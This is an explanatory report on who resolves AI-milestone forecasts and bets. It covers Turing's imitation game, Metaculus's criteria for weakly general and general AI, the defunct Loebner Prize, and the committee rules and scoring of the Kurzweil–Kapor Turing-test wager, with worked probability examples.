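# Who decides when AI has reached a milestone: judges, panels and fixed criteria in forecasts and bets

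## What a judgment-based milestone question is

A judgment-based milestone question is a forecasting question or bet whose outcome someone has to judge because no instrument can measure it. A thermometer can settle a bet on tomorrow's temperature, but there is no similar instrument for detecting "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. Forecasters' scores and bettors' money therefore depend on someone's judgment of whether AGI has arrived.

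Suppose that in 2026 two engineers, Ruth and Owen, bet $1,000 on "AGI by 2030", and Ruth takes yes. When the date comes, the best AI system writes most of the world's software and passes any written exam, but it needs a person to check its work on long projects and can't pick up a new job the way a trainee does. Ruth and Owen agree on all of this. More facts about the system wouldn't settle the bet, because they disagree about what its terms mean. Ruth says that in 2026 everybody used "AGI" to mean a machine that beats most professionals at most desk work. Owen says he meant something that could replace a colleague, and he asks for his money. They also disagree about the deadline, since "by 2030" could mean before that year begins or before it ends.

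When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

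### Questions, markets and resolution

Resolution is declaring how a question or bet came out, after which forecasts are scored and the loser of a bet pays. The written conditions for it are the resolution criteria, which for Ruth and Owen were three words long. An arbiter is a person or body with the authority to declare the result, and a panel is several people who settle the question together. Discretion is their freedom to decide what the criteria leave open. A fixed criterion, such as a test score above a stated level, is meant to leave no discretion, because anyone can check whether it has been met.

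Forecasting questions come in several forms. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, people enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Manifold runs prediction markets with play money, and Polymarket runs them with real money. Traders on a market typically buy shares that pay a fixed sum, say a dollar, if the question resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO. Someone who thinks the chance is higher than 66% can expect to profit by buying at 66 cents, so people read a price of 66 cents as a 66% chance. In a long-term bet, two named people stake money on what will happen by a date years away, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor did over whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029.

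For many questions, it hardly matters who decides the outcome. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, for example, showed roughly a 66% chance that the AI company would be worth between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion. A company's market value is its share price times its number of shares, so traders can focus on predicting that value and hardly need to guess how someone will describe it afterwards. With "AGI by 2030", they have to predict both what AI will be able to do and whether someone will judge it to be AGI.

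### What Turing proposed, and what he left open

Alan Turing faced the same difficulty with the word "think". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he declined to settle "Can machines think?" by looking at how people commonly use the words, because that would leave the answer to an opinion survey such as a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator's questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator about which of them is which, and the woman tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

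In the version people now call the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. This report calls that person the "human foil", adapting the term "foil" from the philosopher Jack Copeland's introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper. The judge may ask anything, and the machine may use any trick to make the judge choose wrongly. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers and gives an answer that is wrong by exactly a hundred.

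Turing didn't specify how long his test should last or how many games it should include (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science), which leaves gaps for anyone who wants to bet on it. Later contests took their five-minute limit from a forecast he made in passing. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Treating that as a rule makes a large difference. When Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues let interrogators continue for as long as they liked in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), only 4 of 74 games ended within five minutes. Games against a computer averaged about 14 minutes, and games between a man and a woman averaged about 24.

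The skill required of the judges is almost as loosely defined. Turing's 1950 forecast mentions an "average" interrogator, and in a 1952 BBC radio discussion he added that the questioner should not be an expert on machines. By then he was describing a different format, in which a jury questions one hidden player at a time. Judges can have a stake in the verdict even when no money is involved. According to the encyclopedia, Turing saw that jurors in this format might answer "machine" every time, without proper thought, because they feared the embarrassment of being fooled.

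The encyclopedia also lists three rival readings of the pass mark. Suppose interrogators correctly identify the machine 60% of the time. If the standard is Turing's 70%, the machine passes. If the machine must do better than chance at persuading interrogators that it is the human, it fails, because it persuaded them only 40% of the time. The third reading compares the result with the man-and-woman game, so the machine passes if interrogators spot the man in 65% of games and fails if they spot him in 45%. If a bet's only criterion is "passes the Turing test", the loser can dispute the result by appealing to a different reading.

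"I don't want to give a definition of thinking," Turing said on the radio, as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Copeland takes him to have offered success in the game as a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, since a machine could think in a way so unlike a human that any judge would spot it. On that reading, failing the test is weak evidence that a machine can't think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates two disputes: whether a machine can reach the 70% figure, and whether reaching it would show any thought. Written criteria can settle the first for the purposes of a bet, but not the second.

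### Why "AGI" has no agreed test

Turing left one procedure, but researchers have proposed many tests for AGI. The AGI Society compared Astra with these tests and found none that is generally accepted. They include the Wozniak Coffee Test, which involves making coffee; the Nilsson Employment Test; and a list of ten tasks by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

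These proposals measure different things. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares three of the best known. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range. A group of 33 authors borrowed a theory from human intelligence testing and asked whether a system matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, measures only how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Aguilera Briones then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and skill acquisition. It could not be judged under economic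 definitions without evidence that AI had replaced workers. One author did all the scoring, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are open to challenge and may already be out of date, but the disagreement among the definitions is harder to dismiss.

Defining AGI as "human-level" AI still leaves the bet unclear, because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out, the phrase doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what resources. Astra's release also raised the question of whether a bet on "an AI" reaching AGI should count the combined abilities of several systems. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof, and Astra had then formalized and verified it.

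Specialists who have thought about AGI for decades still disagree about whether it has arrived, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models, years before Astra. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that today's machines do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. If Ruth and Owen had named any of the three as arbiter, they would in effect have chosen a definition too.

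### What a good method has to deliver

A way of settling such questions can go wrong in at least six ways, and guarding against one often means giving ground on another.

The result of a milestone question should track the concept people care about. Question writers usually replace a vague concept with an operational definition, which is a list of observable conditions, but the list can fail to capture the concept. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, gives the example of a question about the percentage of labour that machines have automated. A restaurant owner may leave the old kitchen jobs alone and open a new kind of restaurant, with a menu and service that suit machines. A count of old tasks would miss most of that change.

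Forecasters should also be able to foresee how the arbiter will apply the criteria, so that they aren't forecasting the arbiter's personal taste. Different judges should reach the same result from the same evidence. A numerical threshold doesn't always ensure this. On ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's benchmark, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A question that required "85% on ARC-AGI-3" without specifying the software would have needed a judge to decide which score counted. The organization that runs the benchmark also warns that a near-perfect score should not count as proof of AGI.

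Long-running questions need a method of resolution that still works years later. Sempere gives the example of "leading lab". A list of today's leaders would go out of date, so his group defined a leading lab as one that had, in the past two years, done a training run within a factor of a hundred of the largest ever. This definition still works when new labs appear, but only if somebody keeps a record of training runs. He also raises the problem that if AI makes everyone very rich, a payout for having predicted it is worth very little, which biases traders towards NO.

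Wording a question carefully takes a lot of work, and somebody has to pay for it. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five operational definitions of "human-level AGI" alone. Asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers captures a fuzzy concept better than any single question, but it costs more, and forecasters find it dull.

The last requirement is resistance to influence from interested parties. Many definitions of AGI come from the companies that sell the systems, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes, and a company's definition tends to favor what its own model does best. Aguilera Briones compares this with a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The standard may be sound, but outsiders have reason to doubt its independence. Bettors and traders have the same kind of interest once they put money down.

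### What a price means when the judge can err

A forecast on a judgment-based question is a forecast of two things at once, the event and the verdict. In symbols:

P(YES) = P(milestone) × P(judge says yes, given milestone) + P(no milestone) × P(judge says yes, given no milestone)

Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone has a 0.6 chance of being reached. She expects a strict judge, who would answer YES with probability 0.7 if the milestone is reached and 0.05 if it isn't. Her forecast for YES should then be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44. A reader who takes 0.44 as her estimate for the milestone itself will be 16 percentage points below her actual estimate of 0.6.

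Scoring rules reward the forecaster for reporting the lower number, the chance that the question resolves YES. One common rule, the Brier score, penalizes a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0. If YES has a 0.44 chance, a forecast of 0.44 has an expected penalty of 0.246, while reporting 0.60, her belief about AI, raises the expected penalty to 0.272.

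With this judge, the price can also overstate the milestone's chance. It does so whenever that chance is below about 14%, because false alarms are then more likely than misses. Some doubt remains even after the question resolves. The probability that the milestone happened is 0.42/0.44, or about 95%, after a YES and 0.18/0.56, or about 32%, after a NO.

All of this assumes that "milestone" has a meaning independent of the judge's ruling. For AGI, each reader has to supply that meaning, and the 0.7 is then the chance that the judge will agree with that reader. Ruth and Owen could therefore start from the same price, do the same calculation correctly and get different probabilities.

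### Five ways of settling the question

With fixed criteria, the question's writers list conditions in advance, as Metaculus does in its definitions of general AI, and the question is resolved by checking whether they have been met. A committee with written rules reaches its own verdict by following a procedure the parties agreed on beforehand, as in Kurzweil and Kapor's wager. Named individuals can also decide on their own judgment, whether they are the bettors, a third person the bettors trust or the creator of a market. An expert panel either deliberates and rules or takes a vote. In a vote-share question, the result is the share of the panel that chooses an answer at a later date, similar to the Gallup poll that Turing dismissed. A language model can also read the criteria and the evidence and return the verdict.

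## The case for fixed criteria: how Metaculus defines general AI

Ruth and Owen would have had much less to argue about if they had bet on a list of test results. Some bettors insist on such a list. The creator of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* promised to resolve the market YES if weak AGI had arrived and "industry experts" agreed. One trader wanted to bet but refused those terms, saying industry experts are biased, and asked for a definition instead.

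Anyone can look up a test score, so the loser of a bet doesn't have to take the result on trust. Forecasters also know what they are forecasting. The Manifold market took its idea of weak AGI from a Metaculus question, and another trader bet on NO after reading that question's criteria, which required one "unified" system to do everything on a list, including playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To make that bet, the trader had to think about AI rather than a future judge's temperament. Lobbying is also hard under fixed criteria. A company that wants people to call its product AGI can lobby the members of a panel, but lobbying can't raise a test score from 84% to 85%.

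A good list of conditions brings the judge's error rates in the earlier formula for P(YES) close to zero. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a system will meet the conditions. She expects the site to answer YES with probability 0.98 if a system meets them and 0.01 if none does. Her forecast should be 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.592, close to her 0.6 estimate for the milestone. With the strict judge in the earlier example, she had to report 0.44.

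Without fixed criteria, forecasters can make predictions that nobody knows how to score. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that in a year's time. The review graded the previous year's ten predictions, counting two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. It has a sensible rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, not only the easiest, but that doesn't help with "AGI 2027", which has no conditions. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, which defined AGI before forecasting it. LEAP's AGI outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel's median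 date was 2050. Readers may think that definition too strict, but they can tell what the panel is forecasting.

### Four conditions for "weakly general AI"

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters when someone would publicly announce such a system. The question opened in January 2020 and lists four conditions that a typical college-educated person should find easy to meet.

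The system must reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", a medal in a contest for conversational programs.

The system must also score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers work out by common sense. In "Mara lent Ivy an umbrella because she had two", "she" is Mara, but if the sentence ended "because she had none", "she" would be Ivy. The grammar is the same both times, so working out the pronoun takes some knowledge of umbrellas and lending. The suggested data set is Winogrande, or a comparable one on which people score above 90%.

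The third condition requires the system to reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. In 2016, that meant a score of 600 out of 800. The system may see only images of the exam pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.

Finally, the system must learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. It may use only the picture on the screen and the standard controls. The game is difficult for programs that learn by trial and error from their score, because the player has to climb, jump and dodge for some time before earning any points. The 100-hour limit excludes programs that learn by playing for years in simulation.

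### Harder conditions for "general AI"

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened seven months later with stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to expose it as a machine. According to The Decoder, the test is multimodal, so the conversation goes beyond text. The system must also control a robot body well enough to assemble a model car.

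The other two conditions are benchmark scores. The system must average 90% across the subjects in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and score at least 75% in each one. It must also solve 90% of the programming problems in APPS, with one attempt at each.

An overall score isn't enough to check whether a system has met these thresholds, even though they look exact. If a company publishes only its model's average MMLU score, readers can't tell whether the model reached 75% in every subject. And if more than 10% of the problems in APPS contained errors that made correct programs fail, no system could reach 90% without cheating.

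### What counts as one system

Both questions require a "unified" system. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 could handle text, and DeepMind's program Agent57 could play Atari games, but neither could do both. Without this requirement, a developer could have put the two behind one menu and called the result general.

The weak question gives examples of what a "unified" system could do, such as explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or describe what it was doing and name the objects on the screen while playing the game. Manifold's copy of the general question adds that the system should be applicable to many problems, not a set of parts that each specialize in one task.

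A determined developer could satisfy this wording without building anything very general, by training an existing language model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same network would then do all of the tasks and could talk about them. But further training on one task can make a network worse at unrelated ones, so the result might be less general than the original model.

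Modern AI agents raise a problem that the question's author had less reason to think about in 2020. Suppose an agent can't play *Montezuma's Revenge* well itself, so it writes a separate program to play the game, trains it for 90 hours and reports on its progress. Under the written definition, someone could describe this as a single capable system using a tool, or as two systems, one of which can only play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

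### A prize that nobody awards

The weak question uses the Loebner Prize's Turing test, presumably so that Metaculus didn't have to write its own rules. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, reconstructs those rules from archived pages. The 2018 final had four judges, four programs, four human foils and four rounds. In each round, a judge spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one person by instant message. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver.

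Four judges are too few to measure precisely how well a program imitates a person. If a program were a perfect imitator, each judge could only guess and would have a 50% chance of being wrong. The program would then have an 11/16 chance, or about 69%, of fooling at least two of the four judges and winning the silver medal. A much poorer program, with a 25% chance of fooling each judge, would win silver about 26% of the time. Metaculus wants a system that passes "reliably", and one contest of this size couldn't show that.

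The organizers last held the Loebner Prize contest in 2019, in a very different format without judges, and then discontinued it. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened two years after the final contest. Its five forecasters produced a median of July 2031, but the question resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025 because the contest no longer existed.

The question on weakly general AI remained usable because it requires only a test "of the type that would win" the medal. No one has to award the medal, but someone still has to decide what type of test would have earned it. If a short chat with members of the public is enough, a system could meet the condition years before it could pass long questioning by people who know how chatbots fail.

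Metaculus's administrators chose the harder reading. They noted that judges in past Loebner contests had asked the programs Winograd schema questions, which suggested that the judges knew what to look for. The administrators therefore interpreted the condition as "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". The rules of the 2018 final support this reading, since 25 minutes is a long time for a program to pass as human. But the ruling doesn't specify how well informed a judge has to be, or whether the judges may know the human foils personally, which would make the test much harder for a machine.

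The ruling also determines how difficult the whole question is. The 2023 post rates the Turing test as the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one, so a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. At the time, forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four conditions by July 2024, which the post described as hard to imagine. The question was still open after that date.

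Other questions had the same problem. By December 2024, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed to new predictions with 791 forecasters and a community forecast of 60%. No contest was left to award a silver medal, so the forecasters were partly predicting a decision about what "silver" meant.

One remedy is to drop the prize and define the test directly, as Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) does. The test can use any format and any medium that allows natural language, as long as the AI tries to pass as human and the judges try to tell it from the human foils. The question defines "long", "informed" and "adversarial" separately.

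Bettors disagree about whether even a well-defined test of this kind measures the right thing. In Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a trader who was betting heavily on NO thought anything less than true AGI was unlikely to pass. Another called the test nearly useless, because many humans would fail it if the examiners seriously suspected them of being machines. That objection applies more to a fixed pass mark than to a comparison with human foils, because the foils' results would show how often judges mistake people for machines.

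### Capable systems that nobody tests

A question about published results can stay open long after a system could have passed. Companies don't build their products to pass the Turing test, for example. A judge can identify most public chatbots by asking how to make chemical weapons, because they respond with a lecture. Chatbots also give themselves away by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, whose program Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, said that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably say "no idea", and that an exact figure would seem less human. A developer could train a model to avoid both habits, but the question resolves only if somebody does so and then holds the test.

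The limit on SAT exams in the training data has a similar weakness. A model trained on much of the internet has probably been trained on more than ten SAT exams, but AI companies rarely disclose exactly what they train on. Outsiders who can check a model's score therefore can't check whether its training data stayed within the limit.

Companies also stop reporting results on a benchmark once it becomes too easy. By 2025, most of the best models had no published score on either MMLU or APPS, although earlier models had come close to the 90% average required on MMLU. GPT-4o, for example, scored 88.7%.

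GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted the AGI claims of September 2026, far exceeds some criteria on the weak list but has not been shown to meet others. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Such a system can easily score 600 on the SAT. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions. It could probably handle *Montezuma's Revenge* too, but this has not been demonstrated. For Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

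Somebody also has to pay for a test. Running Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize exists to run that benchmark, but no organization is responsible for staging Loebner-style finals or for testing language models on 100 hours of a 1984 video game.

Forecasters have to include the chance that the required tests won't be run or published. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a capable system will exist by the end of 2027. She sees a 50% chance that anyone will publish a qualifying run of the game and a 60% chance that anyone will stage a suitable Turing test. If the three are independent, her forecast for YES is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 29%, with most of her doubt being about what testers will do.

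### "Three out of four"

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, argued on X that AI had already met three of the four conditions for weakly general AI. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT45 AI News List* (2026), Mollick said that GPT-4.5 had passed a Turing test equivalent to the Loebner one and that only the Atari game remained. Blockchain.News also lists GPT-3 among the models that had met the benchmarks.

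The tally supports the complaint that an old video game was keeping the question from resolving, but it depends on two generous readings. GPT-4.5's best-known success came in five-minute conversations, not 25 minutes with an informed and hostile judge, so the Turing condition was still open on the administrators' interpretation. The tally also combines results from different models, while the question requires one system to do everything. This objection is weaker because newer models can generally match older ones on language and mathematics tests, but a strict reader would still want to see one system achieve all the results.

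Some people had lost patience with the list earlier. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a 2025 post, considered the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 appeared. The post tested Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, on video games, partly because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* condition, and found that it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colors. So the game condition, though it may look pedantic, still measured a real weakness in 2025.

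The opposite worry is that a system could meet every condition and still not be general AI. Most of the tasks on both lists are short, so an AI could pass them all and still be unable to do the weeks-long projects that make up much of a professional's work. Owen made this complaint in the bet with Ruth. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the market's creator will hesitate to call the winning system AGI when the general question resolves. The market stood at 76% for yes, but this is weak evidence because it had only a handful of traders and very little play money.

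### Who declares the result

The questions always gave arbiters some role. In Manifold's copy of the general question's text, a public demonstration that meets every condition can resolve the question. So can a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could meet the conditions, or a majority vote of a special committee of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses in good faith.

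These extra routes let the question resolve when a system can obviously do everything on the list but nobody has run the tests, such as using it to build a model car. But they give up much of what made fixed criteria attractive. Developers have an interest in the answer, and someone has to decide whether their statement is credible. The committee has only three voters, and one of them picks the other two, who are the kind of "industry experts" a trader might reject as biased.

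This would matter little if a committee only confirmed the obvious, because the forecast would be almost as predictable as with a list alone. It would matter more if the committee had to decide whether an agent with a separate game-playing program is "unified", since the list was supposed to prevent that kind of judgment.

### What the forecasts show

The two lists have been in use for years, so their forecasts can be compared over time, although the administrators' ruling shows that a condition's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. The Decoder reported that the median date for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020 and later moved to October 2042. About a year after that, it was January 2026, and it then moved to a later date.

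| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI (median) | General AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and June 2026, AI systems improved quickly, yet the median forecast for weakly general AI shifted to a date eight months later. Mollick and the researcher Stefan Schubert had already remarked in February that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they did before ChatGPT, according to Blockchain.News. A forecast of AI ability alone would probably not have shifted this way. Forecasters may have read the written conditions more carefully, or noticed that no one was running the remaining tests. It is also unclear how many of them were forecasting those conditions rather than their own idea of AGI.

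In the October 2026 Metaculus forecasts, the middle half of the range ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. The first of those dates has passed, and nobody had reported a resolution of either question by early December 2026. The earliest quarter of the weakly general AI forecast could still turn out to be right, because the question concerns the date when a qualifying system was publicly announced. A ruling in 2027 could name a system from the summer of 2026.

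### Several questions instead of one

Defenders of fixed criteria can concede most of these faults and reply, as Sempere would, that the mistake was to rely on a single list. Readers can already compare several lists on Metaculus. In October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for weakly general AI, May 2029 for the long, informed, adversarial Turing test and June 2033 for general AI. General AI also requires a long adversarial Turing test, so the four-year gap between the last two dates suggests that forecasters expected the remaining conditions, such as the model car, to take longer. The comparison is rough because different people answered each question, but readers can learn more from it than from any one of the dates.

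Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, developed the idea further for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They break a broad question that no one could resolve directly into smaller questions about things people can measure within a short time. Forecasters answer the small questions, and the analysts combine the answers into an index that bears on the broad one. If one measure stops working, as the Loebner Prize did, the analysts lose part of the index instead of the whole question.

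An index also handles uneven progress better than a list whose conditions must all be met. Suppose a system scores 1.0 for exams, 0.9 for software, 0.5 for adversarial conversation and 0.2 for learning new games, where 1.0 means fully meeting the standard. It fails the all-or-nothing list, just as a system with four zeros would. With equal weights, its index is 0.65, so a reader can see that it has made a lot of progress but still falls short.

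That may be enough for a policymaker who wants to follow AI progress. A bet also needs a cutoff, and the choice of weights can then decide who wins. Suppose Ruth and Owen agreed that an index above 0.6 counts as AGI. With equal weights, Ruth would win. But Owen cares most about whether a machine can pick up a new job. If learning new games got half the weight for that reason, and the other three measures split the rest equally, the same system would score 0.5 and Owen would win. They could check the arithmetic without a judge, but they would have to agree on the weights before they bet.

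## The case for a committee with written rules: the Kurzweil–Kapor wager

Ruth and Owen might never agree on the weights. In 2026 neither knows which tests will still exist in 2030, and each would insist on numbers that favor their own side. They could agree instead on who will work out the details later, how those people will be chosen and what they may not change. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor did this in 2002 for their 27-year bet.

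Kurzweil and Kapor's written rules fix the main features of the Turing test, including the length of the interviews and the number of judges the machine has to fool. A committee settles the rest when someone calls for a test. The best argument for this arrangement is that nobody in 2002 could have specified the equipment for a test in 2029, but the two men could make sure that neither would choose it alone.

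### The bet and the two arguments

Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager through its Long Bets project. Kapor later said he would double, triple or quadruple the stake, according to Kelly's *The Million Dollar Long Bet* (2008).

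The phrase "by 2029" could have caused the same argument about the deadline that Ruth and Owen had, but the detailed terms give Kurzweil until the end of 2029.

In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) argued that people learn mostly from experience. They have bodies and feelings, and much of what they know about being human has never been written down, so a machine that learned from scanned books would miss it. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect SAT score, but not one that would fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it" who asked about human experience.

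Kurzweil replied on the same page that computing power was growing exponentially and that scientists would learn to copy the brain's methods. He expected tiny scanners to travel through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years. He thought a machine with human-level language could then read all of human literature. He also argued that no set of simple tricks would get a machine through a properly designed test, so passing would show fully human-level intelligence.

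In KurzweilAI's *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil conceded one of Kapor's points. A machine has no human past, so it must invent one and keep the story straight for hours, which is difficult even for people. Kurzweil concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass as human, and said he was betting on this.

Settling the bet doesn't require deciding which man reasoned better. If one of today's language models passes, Kurzweil wins, even though these models learned largely from text, the method Kapor doubted, and not from the brain scans Kurzweil expected. The essays still matter because the rules give them a role in choosing the committee.

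### Who sits on the committee

The rules in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) set up a three-member committee. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, either by serving themselves or by naming someone else. If either man is unavailable and has named nobody, the Long Now Foundation fills his seat with the person who best represents the views in his essay, so both sides would still be represented if the bettors died before the bet was settled.

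Those two members choose a third together. If they can't agree, the foundation appoints someone it considers qualified to represent a "middle ground" position.

This is more balanced than the special committee in Metaculus' question on general AI, where the question's author picks the other two members. But either side can force the foundation to choose by rejecting every name the other suggests, and a member who expects the foundation's choice to be sympathetic has a reason to do that. If the committee decides by majority, the third member has the deciding vote whenever the other two split along the lines of the bet. The rules don't specify how the committee votes. They leave it to devise its own procedure for breaking deadlocks, which it might also fail to agree on.

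A middle position is also hard to define. In 2002, it might have been that machines would pass the test some decades after 2029. By 2029, the dispute may be about whether a particular chatbot's performance should count, and someone who was neutral in 2002 could have firm views on that question.

Every committee member, judge and foil must be a "Human", which the rules define as a biological person as people understood the term in 2001. The definition excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, for example through an external computer or brain implants. Read literally, it could disqualify almost anyone who works with a chatbot. Somebody therefore has to adopt the sensible reading, which is that judges and foils may not get help from a machine during the test.

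### What happens in a trial

The committee first writes the detailed procedure, including the equipment, the instructions for everyone involved and the checks on the test's integrity. Its main goal is to prevent cheating. Where the rules don't cover something, the committee should follow Turing's 1950 paper as closely as it can.

The committee then appoints three judges and three human foils. The judges should not know the foils personally or by reputation, since a judge who recognized a foil could identify the machine by elimination. The rules set no standard of expertise for the judges, but both bettors seem to have expected good ones. Kapor wrote of a smart judge, and Kurzweil's argument that passing requires human-level intelligence depends on a competent one.

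Each judge interviews the machine and the three foils by instant message for two hours apiece, a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours for the trial. Two hours is far longer than the Loebner final's 25 minutes, so a judge has time to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a game or ask about a childhood story again from another angle.

The foils try to seem as human as possible, and so does the machine. All four may lie about their lives.

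The machine can be any nonbiological intelligence, in hardware and software, with no biological neurons. This avoids much of the trouble Metaculus had with "unified" systems. Five programs working together behind one chat window would seem to qualify, because the judges assess only the conversation.

### Two tests, both of which the machine must pass

After the interviews, each judge labels each of the four candidates as human or machine. The machine passes the verdict test, officially the "Human Determination Test", if at least two of the three judges call it human.

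Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human. A candidate's median rank is the middle one of its three ranks. The machine passes the ranking test if its median is at least as high as the medians of two or more foils. In this example it passes:

| | Machine | Foil A | Foil B | Foil C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
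| Judge 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Median** | **3** | **4** | **3** | **1** |

The machine beats Foil C and ties with Foil B. A tie is enough, so it has matched or beaten two foils.

Requiring the machine to pass both tests protects Kapor more than Kurzweil. Gullible judges might call every candidate human, including a machine they find noticeably odd. The machine would pass the verdict test, but they would probably rank it last, and Kapor would still win. Very suspicious judges might call every candidate a machine. Comparing the machine with the foils would reveal this, but the machine would still fail the verdict test. Kurzweil therefore depends on the committee to choose judges who are willing to call someone human.

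Suppose each judge independently takes the machine for human with probability p. The chance that exactly two judges do so is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three do is p³. Together these give

P(pass the verdict test) = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.5 the result is 0.5, and at p = 0.7 it is 0.784. Taking a majority of three exaggerates the machine's advantage or disadvantage. If the committee replaced easily fooled judges, for whom p is 0.7, with experts for whom it is 0.3, the machine's chance would fall from 78% to 22%. If the judges all noticed the same flaw, their verdicts would not be independent, and the result would be closer to p.

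The ranking test is slightly generous to a machine that judges can't distinguish from a person. Suppose the judges rank four such candidates at random. A candidate fails if at least two others have a strictly higher median, so without ties exactly two of the four would always fail. Ties sometimes save one or both of them:

- With probability 7/9, two candidates have a median of 3 or 4 and two have a median of 1 or 2. The lower two fail.
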